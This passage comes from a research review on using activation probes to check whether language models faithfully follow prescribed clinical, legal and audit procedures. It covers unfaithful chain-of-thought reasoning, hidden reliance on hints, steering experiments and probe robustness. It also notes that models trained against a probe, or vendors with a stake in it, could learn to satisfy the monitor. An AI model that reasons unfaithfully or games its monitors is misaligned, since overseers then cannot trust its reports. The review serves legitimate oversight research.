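About three hundred human-labelled examples are too few to train a good probe, so researchers generate more. Angdembay and colleagues compared two methods of doing this. In the first, they gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and told it to write a justification, then trained a probe to distinguish these justifications from the model's own solutions. The probes could do this in all seven models they tried, but failed on reasoning that humans had marked as unfaithful. On wrong answers, their average AUROC was 0.43 for Llama, and on right answers they did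 not beat chance significantly in either model tested. A probe trained on runs in which someone told the model to read a statute by its purpose could easily fail in the same way.

The second recipe starts from maths problems that the model got wrong. The researchers added a hint towards the correct answer and kept the runs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with runs on problems the model had solved unaided. Both groups end in correct answers, so a probe cannot separate them by correctness, but it can separate them by difficulty, because the model had failed the hinted problems when it had no hint.

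Here the researchers did run the missing control:

| Classifier's input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations from the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Text of the reasoning | 0.611 | 0.751 |

With the question alone, a probe scores about halfway between 0.5 and its final score. Using the activations after the reasoning raises the score by about 0.08 to 0.11 over the best simpler classifier. So the probe seems to detect partly doubt and partly something else, at least for these two models and these problems.

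The hint-trained probes sometimes transfer to the human annotations. Llama's probes, trained on maths problems, had an average AUROC of 0.616 on unfaithful wrong answers (p = 0.017). A probe trained on the question alone with the same labels scored 0.413, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. Qwen's probes did not transfer from maths. When the training problems were logic puzzles instead, Qwen's probes transferred and Llama's did not. Nobody can yet predict which kind of training problem will work for which model.

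These labels are also noisier than they look. When the model tried again without a hint, it solved 59% of the problems for which it had supposedly needed one.

### Before, during and after the reasoning

A probe applied before the reasoning starts can only predict what the model will do. By the end of the reasoning, the activations also contain information about everything the model has written, so a probe applied there may detect nothing that a careful reader of the text couldn't.

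Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, followed one decision through this whole span. Their assistant listens to a group conversation and has to choose whether to speak up or stay silent, much as a clinical assistant might flag a concern or let it pass. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B to predict the model's own choice:

| Where the probe takes its reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
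| A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| At the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Word statistics of the prompt, no activations | 0.631 |

For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the activations predicted the decision no better than the wording of the conversation did. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late. That is plausible, but they sampled only four positions within the reasoning and 196 cases, and the jump to 0.976 would also be expected if the model had by then written down what it was going to do. They make the same point about a related probe, which predicted the model's stated reason for speaking. That probe agreed with the stated reason at the end of the reasoning, but little of that agreement was present before the reasoning began.

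They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. Its choice was readable at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. It made better decisions than the version that reasoned, so requiring reasoning that a supervisor could inspect made decisions worse in this task.

Mendi and Bent describe the effect of the written reasoning's content on decisions as modest but reliable. Cutting the reasoning off partway changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, which suggests that much of the effect of the cut came from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did pull decisions back towards the original ones.

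Results on a different task were nearly the opposite. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model will call an outside tool, such as a search function, to meet a user's request. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Just before the first word of reasoning, linear probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end.

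They then steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between runs with a tool call and runs without one. The strongest setting changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated task changed none. When steering caused Qwen to make a call it would not otherwise have made, the written reasoning often included invented facts or wishes to support the call. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Steering changed Qwen's output from an explanation that it couldn't play music to reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

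The evidence that the models decide first and think afterwards is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers applied the steering vector throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the changed decisions don't show that the early state determined the decision. The prompt may also make the choice easy to predict, since a model is unlikely to call a tool when none fits the request. The main results include no comparison with a classifier that uses only the prompt, and in Why2Speak this comparison made the early signal look unimpressive.

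Even if a probe can read the decision before the model starts writing, the model may still have followed the stroke guideline. It could have added up the patient's points while processing the referral letter. The early signal is evidence of deference only if it tracks the cardiologist's opinion in cases where the opinion and the score favor different decisions. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning should outperform a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the written text.

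### Wrong steps and unused steps

A reviewer who learns that something went wrong will want to know where. A step can be wrong, or the model can ignore it. For example, a model might wrongly give the 78-year-old only one point for her age and act on the resulting total of two. Or it might correctly write "total: 3" but then ignore the total and do what the cardiologist prefers. Most methods for checking single steps look for errors in the steps.

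Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the point where a solution goes irretrievably wrong. They took failed maths solutions from two sizes of Qwen3, restarted the model from many points along each, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the one after which the success rate never again rises above 10%. This method takes many extra runs, so they tested whether a probe could find the step from the activations.

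The probes could not reliably point to the step where a solution failed. Failing steps tend to come about 70% to 75% of the way through, so a simple rule is to guess the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 failed solutions. On the larger model, only one probe was tested for this, and it did worse than the rule every time. Averaging several probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the activations may hold a little more information about the failing step than the length does. The labels were also noisy, because each came from only a few restarts.

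Another of their probes, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, shows that an overall score can be misleading. Its AUROC was 0.81, but on the larger model it rated 81% of the solutions that failed because of a single step as probably correct.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues had more success with a far more elaborate method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). They replaced part of every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with a transcoder, a substitute trained to do nearly the same computation using a small number of active features. For each step of the written reasoning, they graphed which features influenced which others and the output. A classifier then predicted whether the step was correct from the graph's shape, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

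| Task | AUROC, graph method | AUROC, ordinary probes | False positives when catching 95% of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.54 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.54 | 37% |
| School word problems | 0.70 | 0.56 | 80% |

Zhao and colleagues also corrected some of the faulty steps by changing individual features, so at least some features in these graphs help cause the errors. But the patterns that marked an error differed from task to task, and the researchers say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. The graph also describes the model with its substitute parts, not the model a hospital would run. The classifier has learned to recognise incorrect steps, so it might pass a correct sum that had no influence on the recommendation.

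Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, come closer to detecting unused steps. They took correct solutions to hard maths problems that five models could not usually solve without writing out their reasoning, and removed sentences as long as the rest still led to the right answer. They then used a probe to distinguish the sentences that had to stay from those that could be removed, using only the activations up to that point. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

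This is the best evidence so far that activations contain information about a step's role that a reader misses. However, a removable step may still have been used, which matters in regulated work. The 78-year-old qualifies for treatment even without her diabetes, so a sentence about it would be classed as removable. The guideline still requires the model to count diabetes, and the model may well have done so.

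Corrupting a step tests its influence more directly than deleting it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered one step at a time, cut off everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. In three models, the effect was largest 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and later steps had little effect. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of one set of logic problems right, but corrupting its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer, so its written steps could hardly have been producing those answers.

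In Gemma, a probe also found information that the model failed to use. In a bracket-matching task, a linear probe on the model's activations predicted the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, while the model got every answer wrong.

### Training the written reasoning to match the probe

If the written reasoning and the probe's reading disagree, a developer can train the model until they agree. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this with three models on three tasks in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026). The first task used planted hints. The second asked two-part questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" A model can answer that by first identifying Justin Bieber or by recalling the final answer directly. The third task was two-digit multiplication by the school method.

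The multiplication task shows how the researchers obtained labels. To multiply 23 by 47, the model writes 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, then adds them to get 1,081. The researchers change 161 to 164 and let the model continue. If it now writes 1,084, it is adding the numbers on the page. If it still writes 1,081, it got the answer some other way. They train a probe to predict which of these the model will do, using its activations just before the sum.

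Before training, agreement between the written reasoning and the probe ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the two-part questions, the most common mismatch was that the reasoning named an intermediate person whom the probe could not detect in the activations. This happened in 32% to 54% of answers.

The researchers then trained the models in three ways. The simplest method fine-tuned a model only on its own outputs in which the reasoning and the probe agreed. The other two rewarded both agreement and correct answers. Agreement rose significantly in 25 of the 27 combinations of model, task and method. Accuracy barely fell on the hint and two-part questions, and rose on multiplication.

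Agreement can improve because the model reasons differently or because it describes its reasoning differently, and Hong and colleagues found both. In multiplication, the model began to follow its written steps. Among the runs that became faithful, corrupting an intermediate product changed the answer in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards, though the change over the whole test set was smaller. In the other two tasks, the models changed only their reports, and the corresponding figures hardly moved, from 61% to 65% and from 60% to 63%.

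For the stroke guideline, a change like the one in multiplication would make the model add up the points and act on the total. If only its reporting changed, the model would admit to following the cardiologist, which would help a supervisor, but its recommendation would still deviate from the guideline. The gain in candour was also limited. In Qwen3-8B, the most frequent improvement on the hint questions was that the model stopped crediting hints that had *not* affected its answer, though a supervisor would care more about the hints that had.

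Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning has worked less well when the reward doesn't use a probe. Mendi and Bent gave their model a bonus whenever finishing its reasoning changed the decision it would have made partway through. The model did not come to depend more on what the reasoning said, probably because it could earn the bonus by depending only on whether some reasoning was present.

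A model trained with a probe as its reward may learn to satisfy the probe, which could then no longer serve as an independent check. Hong and colleagues therefore measured agreement again with tools they had not trained against, such as the pattern of attention to the intermediate products. Agreement rose by those measures too, though the models were still doing the three tasks they had been trained on.

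## What has been found inside models doing clinical, legal and audit work?

Researchers have found clinical and legal concepts in the activations of language models, and some evidence that models use the clinical ones. No published study seems to show from activations that a model followed a mandated procedure. If a probe can detect from the activations that a patient has diabetes, the concept is present, and if changing that part of the activations changes the recommendation, the model uses it. But to follow the stroke guideline, the model must also give diabetes the right number of points, add them to the patient's other points and act on the total.

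### Disease categories in hospital notes

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) looked for disease categories in eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each with a diagnosis code from a trained medical coder. The codes come from the ICD-9 disease classification, and the researchers sorted the notes into 17 of its chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. Most chapters correspond to organ systems.

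For each chapter, the researchers searched for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on that chapter's notes than on notes from other chapters. At the best layer, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe on the full activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven.

The notes included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so a feature might have responded only to the name of the disease. To check, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and gave the Qwen models only a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction". The diagnosis alone activated between two and three of the ten on average. Notes from the neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one, and sentences about sport or food almost none. The features therefore seem to respond to more than a name, although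 a long note has many more chances to activate a feature than a three-word label.

All this shows that the concepts are present. To test whether the models use them, the researchers asked each model to choose a note's chapter from lettered options, and added the chapter's direction to the activations at the last token. They chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. They also designed four controls:

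- a direction found in the same way after shuffling the chapter labels among the notes;
- the direction of a different chapter;
- random directions of the same length;
- the direction that most directly makes the correct letter the next token, whatever the note is about.

In Qwen3-8B, adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.376 to about 0.444. At a nearby setting, a rise of 0.044 remained after the researchers subtracted the effect of random directions. The letter's own direction was almost unrelated to the chapter's, and adding it did not reproduce the effect. The rise was between 0.04 and 0.08 in all five Qwen models.

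The Gemma results are too weak to support Vaidyanathan and colleagues' conclusion that all eleven models use these concepts. The rise in the Gemma models was between 0.001 and 0.019, and the confidence interval includes zero in two of the six. Subtracting the effect of random directions can also exaggerate the result. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, the chapter's direction raised the probability by only 0.0015, but random directions lowered it by 0.032, so the "chapter-specific" effect is 0.033. The prompt, as printed, also gives the wrong range of codes for eleven of the 17 chapters. For example, it lists circulatory disease as 460–519, which is the ICD-9 range for respiratory disease. If the models received the prompt in that form, it may have caused some of their mistakes.

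Even the Qwen results don't establish what the models do without steering. Adding a vector shows that later layers respond to it, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many different vectors can change the output in the same way, so a vector that works may not be the one the model relies on. Steering also moved the probability by up to 0.283 at some layers of Qwen3-8B and only 0.022 at others, even though the chapters were about equally easy to separate at almost every layer. A compliance probe placed at the layer where it scores best may therefore read information that hardly affects the answer from that layer.

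The role-priming test comes closer to the problem of the cardiologist's opinion. The researchers gave ten of the models the role of a specialist in the patient's kind of disease, the role of a specialist in another kind, or no role. Compared with no role, the right specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The wrong one changed it by at most 0.3 points in the Qwen models and about two points in the instruction-tuned Gemma models, so a misleading role did not pull the models away from the patient's notes. However, the right specialty almost gives away the answer when the question is which organ system a disease belongs to. The models also read the signal for the right chapter more strongly under the right role, but a word like "cardiologist" could strengthen a circulatory signal by itself.

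Finally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the activations predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 orthopaedic questions under each of three roles. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which role each came from. Before any ratings came in, the researchers predicted that raters would prefer the answer that had activated the musculoskeletal concept more strongly.

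Leaving out ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 comparisons, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). It did better where the two activations differed more, with 66% right in the half with the larger gaps and 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter, which implies about 45% in the half with the smaller gaps. The paper's planned analysis doesn't mention splitting the comparisons by gap, and 194 judgments on 38 questions are far from independent, so the 76% result needs repeating on new cases. Topic might also explain it, since an answer written in the role of the wrong specialist may stray from orthopaedics, and the raters could see that in the text. An answer can also stay within orthopaedics and still ignore the guideline.

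### Hazards in the activations but not in the answer

One of the eleven models, II-Medical-8B, chose the same letter for about 98% of the notes, even though its activations separated the chapters very well. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 short cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144, a sensitivity of 0.451. A linear probe on its activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

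The researchers subtract sensitivity from AUROC and call the result a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action. But the two metrics measure different things. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy of 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%, so a large gap remains.

Two other problems shrink it. The program that scored the answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's sensitivity rose to 0.729, so it missed 39 hazards, not 79. The probe, meanwhile, may owe much of its score to where the cases came from. A physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real messages from patients or notes about them, and 188 of those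 200 were harmless. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83

without detecting any danger. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the network has done much with the text, which also suggests that wording does a lot of the work.

Basu and colleagues then tried to make two models detect hazards they had missed. In Qwen, they either held 20 hazard-related features at the level typical of detected hazards or added a vector pointing from missed hazards towards detected ones. In Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 labelled concepts, they suppressed the concepts most associated with hazards.

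| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, standard strength | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, five times the strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
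| Qwen, vector at layer 23, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, ten times the strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at the same strength. They also counted changes only among the hazards, so the table doesn't show whether the vector made the model raise alarms about harmless cases too.

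Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, producing the row of zeros. But intervening on random features also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had this problem with one Gemma model, where a steering strength that worked on Qwen changed only 13 of 1,624 answers. They recommend always reporting how many answers an intervention changed at all, so that nobody mistakes a failed intervention for evidence that a concept is unused.

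The triage study therefore shows that the model's activations contain information about hazards, or at least something closely correlated with it, but not that the model reliably uses that information. A probe for the stroke score could have the same limitation.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried to find where such information gets lost. They gave three open models 60 triage cases and asked for either a multiple-choice letter or a free-text answer. Under both formats, a probe on the activations over the case description could distinguish emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The urgency was harder to read at the token just before the multiple-choice letter, where the tracked medical features were inactive and features tied to the multiple-choice instructions dominated. However, they tracked only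 three medical features per layer, and information from the case could still have reached the answer by other routes. A probe over the referral letter shows only what the model took in, so a designer should also probe close to the answer.

### A prescribed triage algorithm, tested from outside

The best evidence on whether models follow a clinical procedure comes from their behaviour. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Emergency Severity Index, an algorithm for sorting emergency patients into five levels of urgency. A nurse using the index first asks about the main complaint, then uses vital signs and history to narrow down the level.

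The researchers showed the models a conversation between nurse and patient in five growing portions and asked for a level each time. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed the models' performance, but deleting the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed the results at every stage. In another test, models and clinicians could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the reference levels and 1 is perfect agreement, the three clinicians scored about 0.9 and the best model scored 0.295. Yet two of the models found many warning signs in the later turns when the researchers asked them to list them.

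The models seem to skip the narrowing step, which would deviate from the procedure. Activations could show whether information about the vital signs is missing when the model produces its answer, or is present but gets too little weight.

Most other studies of guidelines score the text that models write. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to write out every decision step, with one criterion per step. Shen and colleagues told their judges to grade only the reasoning stated in the response. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for training models to follow guidelines, but its evaluation also compares answers and guideline paths with references, partly using language-model judges. None of these measures tests the production claim.

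### Computing the guideline's concepts openly

A designer can build a system that has to output the guideline's concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores a list of named concepts and another part makes the decision from those scores alone, so other details of the case can affect the decision only by changing a score.

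*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to breast imaging. Radiologists describe breast lesions using BI-RADS, a reporting standard that links features such as an irregular shape or a spiky margin to levels of suspicion. The researchers' system, MedCBR, scores 15 such features on an ultrasound image and predicts whether the lesion is cancer. A language model then writes an explanation based on the prediction, the scores and the relevant part of BI-RADS. The cancer predictions had an AUROC of 94.2% on ultrasound and 84.0% on mammograms.

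However, MedCBR does not make its prediction from the scores:

- strict bottleneck: image → image features → concept scores → diagnosis;
- MedCBR: image → image features → diagnosis, with the concept scores computed alongside.

The diagnosis can therefore depend on something in the image that no concept covers, and the language model will still explain it in terms of BI-RADS. The researchers also tested a strict version, which guarantees that the decision goes through the concepts. It reached 91.8% on ultrasound and 81.8% on mammograms, and training it on reports that followed the guideline raised these scores to 92.0% and 83.1%. The guarantee lowered scores by about two points on ultrasound and one on mammograms, a loss that a regulator might well accept.

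In the same study, a radiologist graded the explanations of several systems on 20 cases. On ultrasound, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5VL-7B followed the guideline's logic almost perfectly, scoring between 98% and 100% for interpreting the concepts, combining them and assigning the BI-RADS grade that matched its description. But the features it described often weren't in the image, and it detected 30% of the cancers and cleared none of the benign lesions.

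A strict bottleneck would suit the stroke guideline well. The language model would read the referral letter and report only whether each risk factor is present, and an ordinary program would add up the points and apply the threshold. The cardiologist's opinion could then affect the recommendation only by making the model misreport a risk factor, and a reviewer could catch that error by checking the letter. The model should report yes or no rather than a probability, because the decimals of a probability can carry other information about the case.

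There must also be no path around the bottleneck. Steerling-8B, from the triage study, has a concept layer, but 99.92% of its concept activations were below 0.01, and changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues think the information took other paths through the network. A bottleneck also needs a procedure that someone can write as a list of concepts and a rule for combining them. This is possible for stroke risk but much harder for the park rule.

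### Legal factors and legal philosophy

American trade-secret law comes closer to such a list than most legal fields. In the 1990s, AI and law researchers drew 26 factors from decided cases, each a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, the defendant's case is stronger if the company claiming the secret took no security measures, and weaker if the defendant bribed one of the company's employees. A lawyer identifies the factors in a new case and argues from earlier cases that share them.

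Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether probes can read these factors from three small open models. Language models generated and labelled nearly 8,000 short passages, most written to express one factor. A human check of 220 passages confirmed 217 of the labels. For every factor in every model, a linear probe at the best of three layers had an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 on new passages. A single sparse autoencoder feature reached at least 0.86, and five features together averaged about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones.

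A classifier that used only words and word pairs also came close to a perfect score, so the probe results are consistent with activations that contain nothing beyond the vocabulary of the passages. The law distinguishes between information that someone *could* obtain by taking a product apart and information that the defendant *did* obtain that way. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single feature for both factors, which suggests that it responds to the topic of reverse engineering and not to the legal distinction. The full probes separated both factors almost perfectly, as did the word counts.

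The study can't show that a model applies the factors, because the models only processed the passages and didn't have to decide who should win. A model could register that a company left its secret formula on an open drive and then rule for the company because the defendant sounds dishonest. Its activations while reading would look the same as those of a model that gave the missing security its proper weight.

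Zhang and Ashley propose some of the missing tests. One uses passages that are worded almost identically but differ in a legally relevant fact, such as whether the company or somebody else took the security measures. Another suppresses or amplifies a feature to see whether the model's output changes, which would show that the model uses the factor. A test of the full method would also have to involve the earlier cases. If a tester swaps in the internal value for "no security measures", the effect on the outcome should depend on how the precedents in the prompt treated that factor. If the swap shifts the outcome towards the defendant by the same amount whatever the precedents held, the model is using the factor but isn't reasoning from cases.

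In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to the park rule. They measured how well models recognise the choice between text and purpose, and 13 other differences of outlook, in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices. Three law-trained annotators labelled 220 opinions from 110 cases on all 14 questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time on average. Text versus purpose was one of the five easiest questions, on which annotators agreed 76% to 81% of the time and the models agreed with them nearly as often.

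In a second task, the models had to predict how an unnamed justice would answer the central question in a case. Without further information, they gave the majority's answer about 91% of the time, probably because they remembered the case. Always giving the majority's answer would score exactly 50%, since the researchers weighted the majority opinion and the dissent equally. When the researchers added a profile of the justice's outlook, drawn from earlier opinions, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the best model reached 71.2%.

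So models can recognise textualism in somebody else's writing and use it, to some extent, to predict that person's vote. This is only weak evidence of how a model itself would decide whether the ambulance may enter the park. Zheng and colleagues measured only outputs, and nobody seems to have trained a probe to detect textual or purposive method in a model's own reasoning.

### An experiment for the audit example

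Nobody seems to have published an activation study of audit judgement either. *AuditWen* (2024) describes an open model for auditors, but its tasks are text tasks such as extracting information, recommending laws and drafting reports. The closest precedent, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), is from outside auditing. It put a low or a high number in front of questions such as how many African countries are in the United Nations and measured how far the number shifted the model's estimates, but it did not examine the model's internal workings.

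An audit experiment could start in the same way. It would test whether a model that can see the ledger still builds its payroll expectation from independent data, as the textbooks advise and the draft American rule would require. New work doesn't need this test if the ledger is kept locked, but a firm may want to check work already done, or files in which the recorded figure appears in several places.

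The cases need some room for judgement. If a company has exactly 120 employees on $50,000 each, a model will multiply and get $6.0 million whatever the ledger shows. If some employees joined partway through the year and others worked overtime, the records might support anything from $5.8 million to $6.2 million, and the ledger could influence where in that range the model ends up. Suppose that it does, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1:

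expectation = (1 − a) × independent estimate + a × recorded figure

To measure *a*, the tester runs the same case with two different ledgers. If the recorded figure is $5.6 million in one and $6.4 million in the other, and the model's average expectations are $5.88 million and $6.12 million, then *a* is 0.24 ÷ 0.80, or 0.3.

Even this modest influence can hide a misstatement. The difference that the auditor sees is

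recorded figure − expectation = (1 − a) × (recorded figure − independent estimate)

If the independent estimate is $6.0 million and the ledger shows $6.4 million, the true difference is $400,000. An auditor who investigates differences above $300,000 should investigate this one. But when *a* is 0.3, the apparent difference shrinks to $280,000, and the auditor accepts the ledger.

Changing the ledger shows only how the model tends to behave on average, so the tester needs the activations to judge a particular run. A probe that can read the recorded figure from them would prove nothing, because the model needs that figure for the comparison anyway. The tester has to replace the activations at the ledger figure in the $6.4 million run with those from the $5.6 million run before the model starts to write, then let it continue.

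| What the tester swaps | If the expectation is independent | If it leans on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded payroll figure | Expectation stays the same, reported difference changes | Expectation moves towards the new figure, reported difference changes less |
| Average pay | Expectation changes in proportion | Expectation changes less than in proportion |

The first row includes a check on whether the swap worked. The recorded figure must affect the comparison even in a fully compliant run, so if the reported difference doesn't change at all, the swap has failed and the unchanged expectation can't be used as evidence. None of the clinical studies had such a convenient test.

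The ledger should be the last document in the prompt. Otherwise the activations at later documents' tokens may already contain information about it, and the tester would have to swap those too. The model must also write out its calculation again after the swap, because the ledger may affect the result through small choices the model makes along the way, such as how many months' pay to assume for new employees. Since those choices vary from run to run, each condition needs a few dozen runs.

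The design also provides runs that are certain to be compliant, which are rare in this field. If the model receives the ledger only after it has written its expectation, a sound method must find that *a* is zero. The tester can use these runs to check the measurement but shouldn't train a probe on them, because the probe might learn only where the ledger appears in the prompt.

The tester would train the probe on cases in which the ledger came first, labeled by the results of the swaps. Each label should include equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate ledgers; otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting that the expectation is close to the recorded figure. The test should use companies that were not in the training data and compare the probe with a language model that is trained on the same labels but given only the working papers.

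No experiment can show that *a* is exactly zero, so someone still has to decide how small it must be. With a weight of *a*, the smallest misstatement that triggers an investigation rises from $300,000 to $300,000 ÷ (1 − *a*). That is about $429,000 when *a* is 0.3 and about $316,000 when it is 0.05. Auditors already decide how precise an expectation has to be, so they could set a limit on *a* in the same terms.

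## Would the check survive updates, new cases and pressure to pass?

Suppose an audit firm builds the payroll probe, and it passes every test on companies outside the training data. Those tests cover one version of one model, one kind of file and one edition of the standard, but vendors replace models and regulators revise standards. A vendor that knows about the probe also has a commercial reason to want good scores from it. A regulator who receives a file of activations has to take somebody's word that they came from the audit being checked.

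### Compression, fine-tuning and new versions

Companies often quantize a model before deploying it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well probes work after such changes if nobody refits them. The study used two small open models and linear probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, involves high stakes, contains personal data, or should be refused. Duan applied each probe unchanged to up to twelve altered versions of its model, at six layers, for 2,520 comparisons in all.

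| Change to the model | Comparisons | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,440 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

The damage is larger than AUROC suggests. The harmfulness probe's median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. In a small side test, AUROC fell more for probes on the model's response than for probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). This matters because a procedure probe would often read the model's reasoning.

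The information usually survives the update in a slightly different form. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The tester can also repair the old probe, which takes less work because it needs no labels. The tester runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair.

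Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two heavily retrained successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.027. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. Duan's refusal probe also used XSTest and was by far the most stable of Duan's four, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's personal-data probe, however, had a large drop in 57% of comparisons.

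A procedure probe is harder to transfer between models than a probe for a property of the prompt, because it predicts what the model does. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models by rotating one model's activations to align with another's on 600 neutral sentences. Simple probes for properties of the prompt kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. A probe for whether the model would switch its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.82 to 0.62, or from 0.78 to 0.71 in a simpler version. Part of the loss arose because the models often gave in to users on different prompts.

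A probe can also fail to transfer to another model even when that model's activations contain the information. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each case by its distance from a shared set of reference examples, so that one probe can serve models of different sizes. Their transferred probes for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes transferred well between a base model and its post-trained version at the tokens of the text being read, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe that detects diabetes in the referral letter might therefore still work after an update that breaks a probe for deference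 to the cardiologist.

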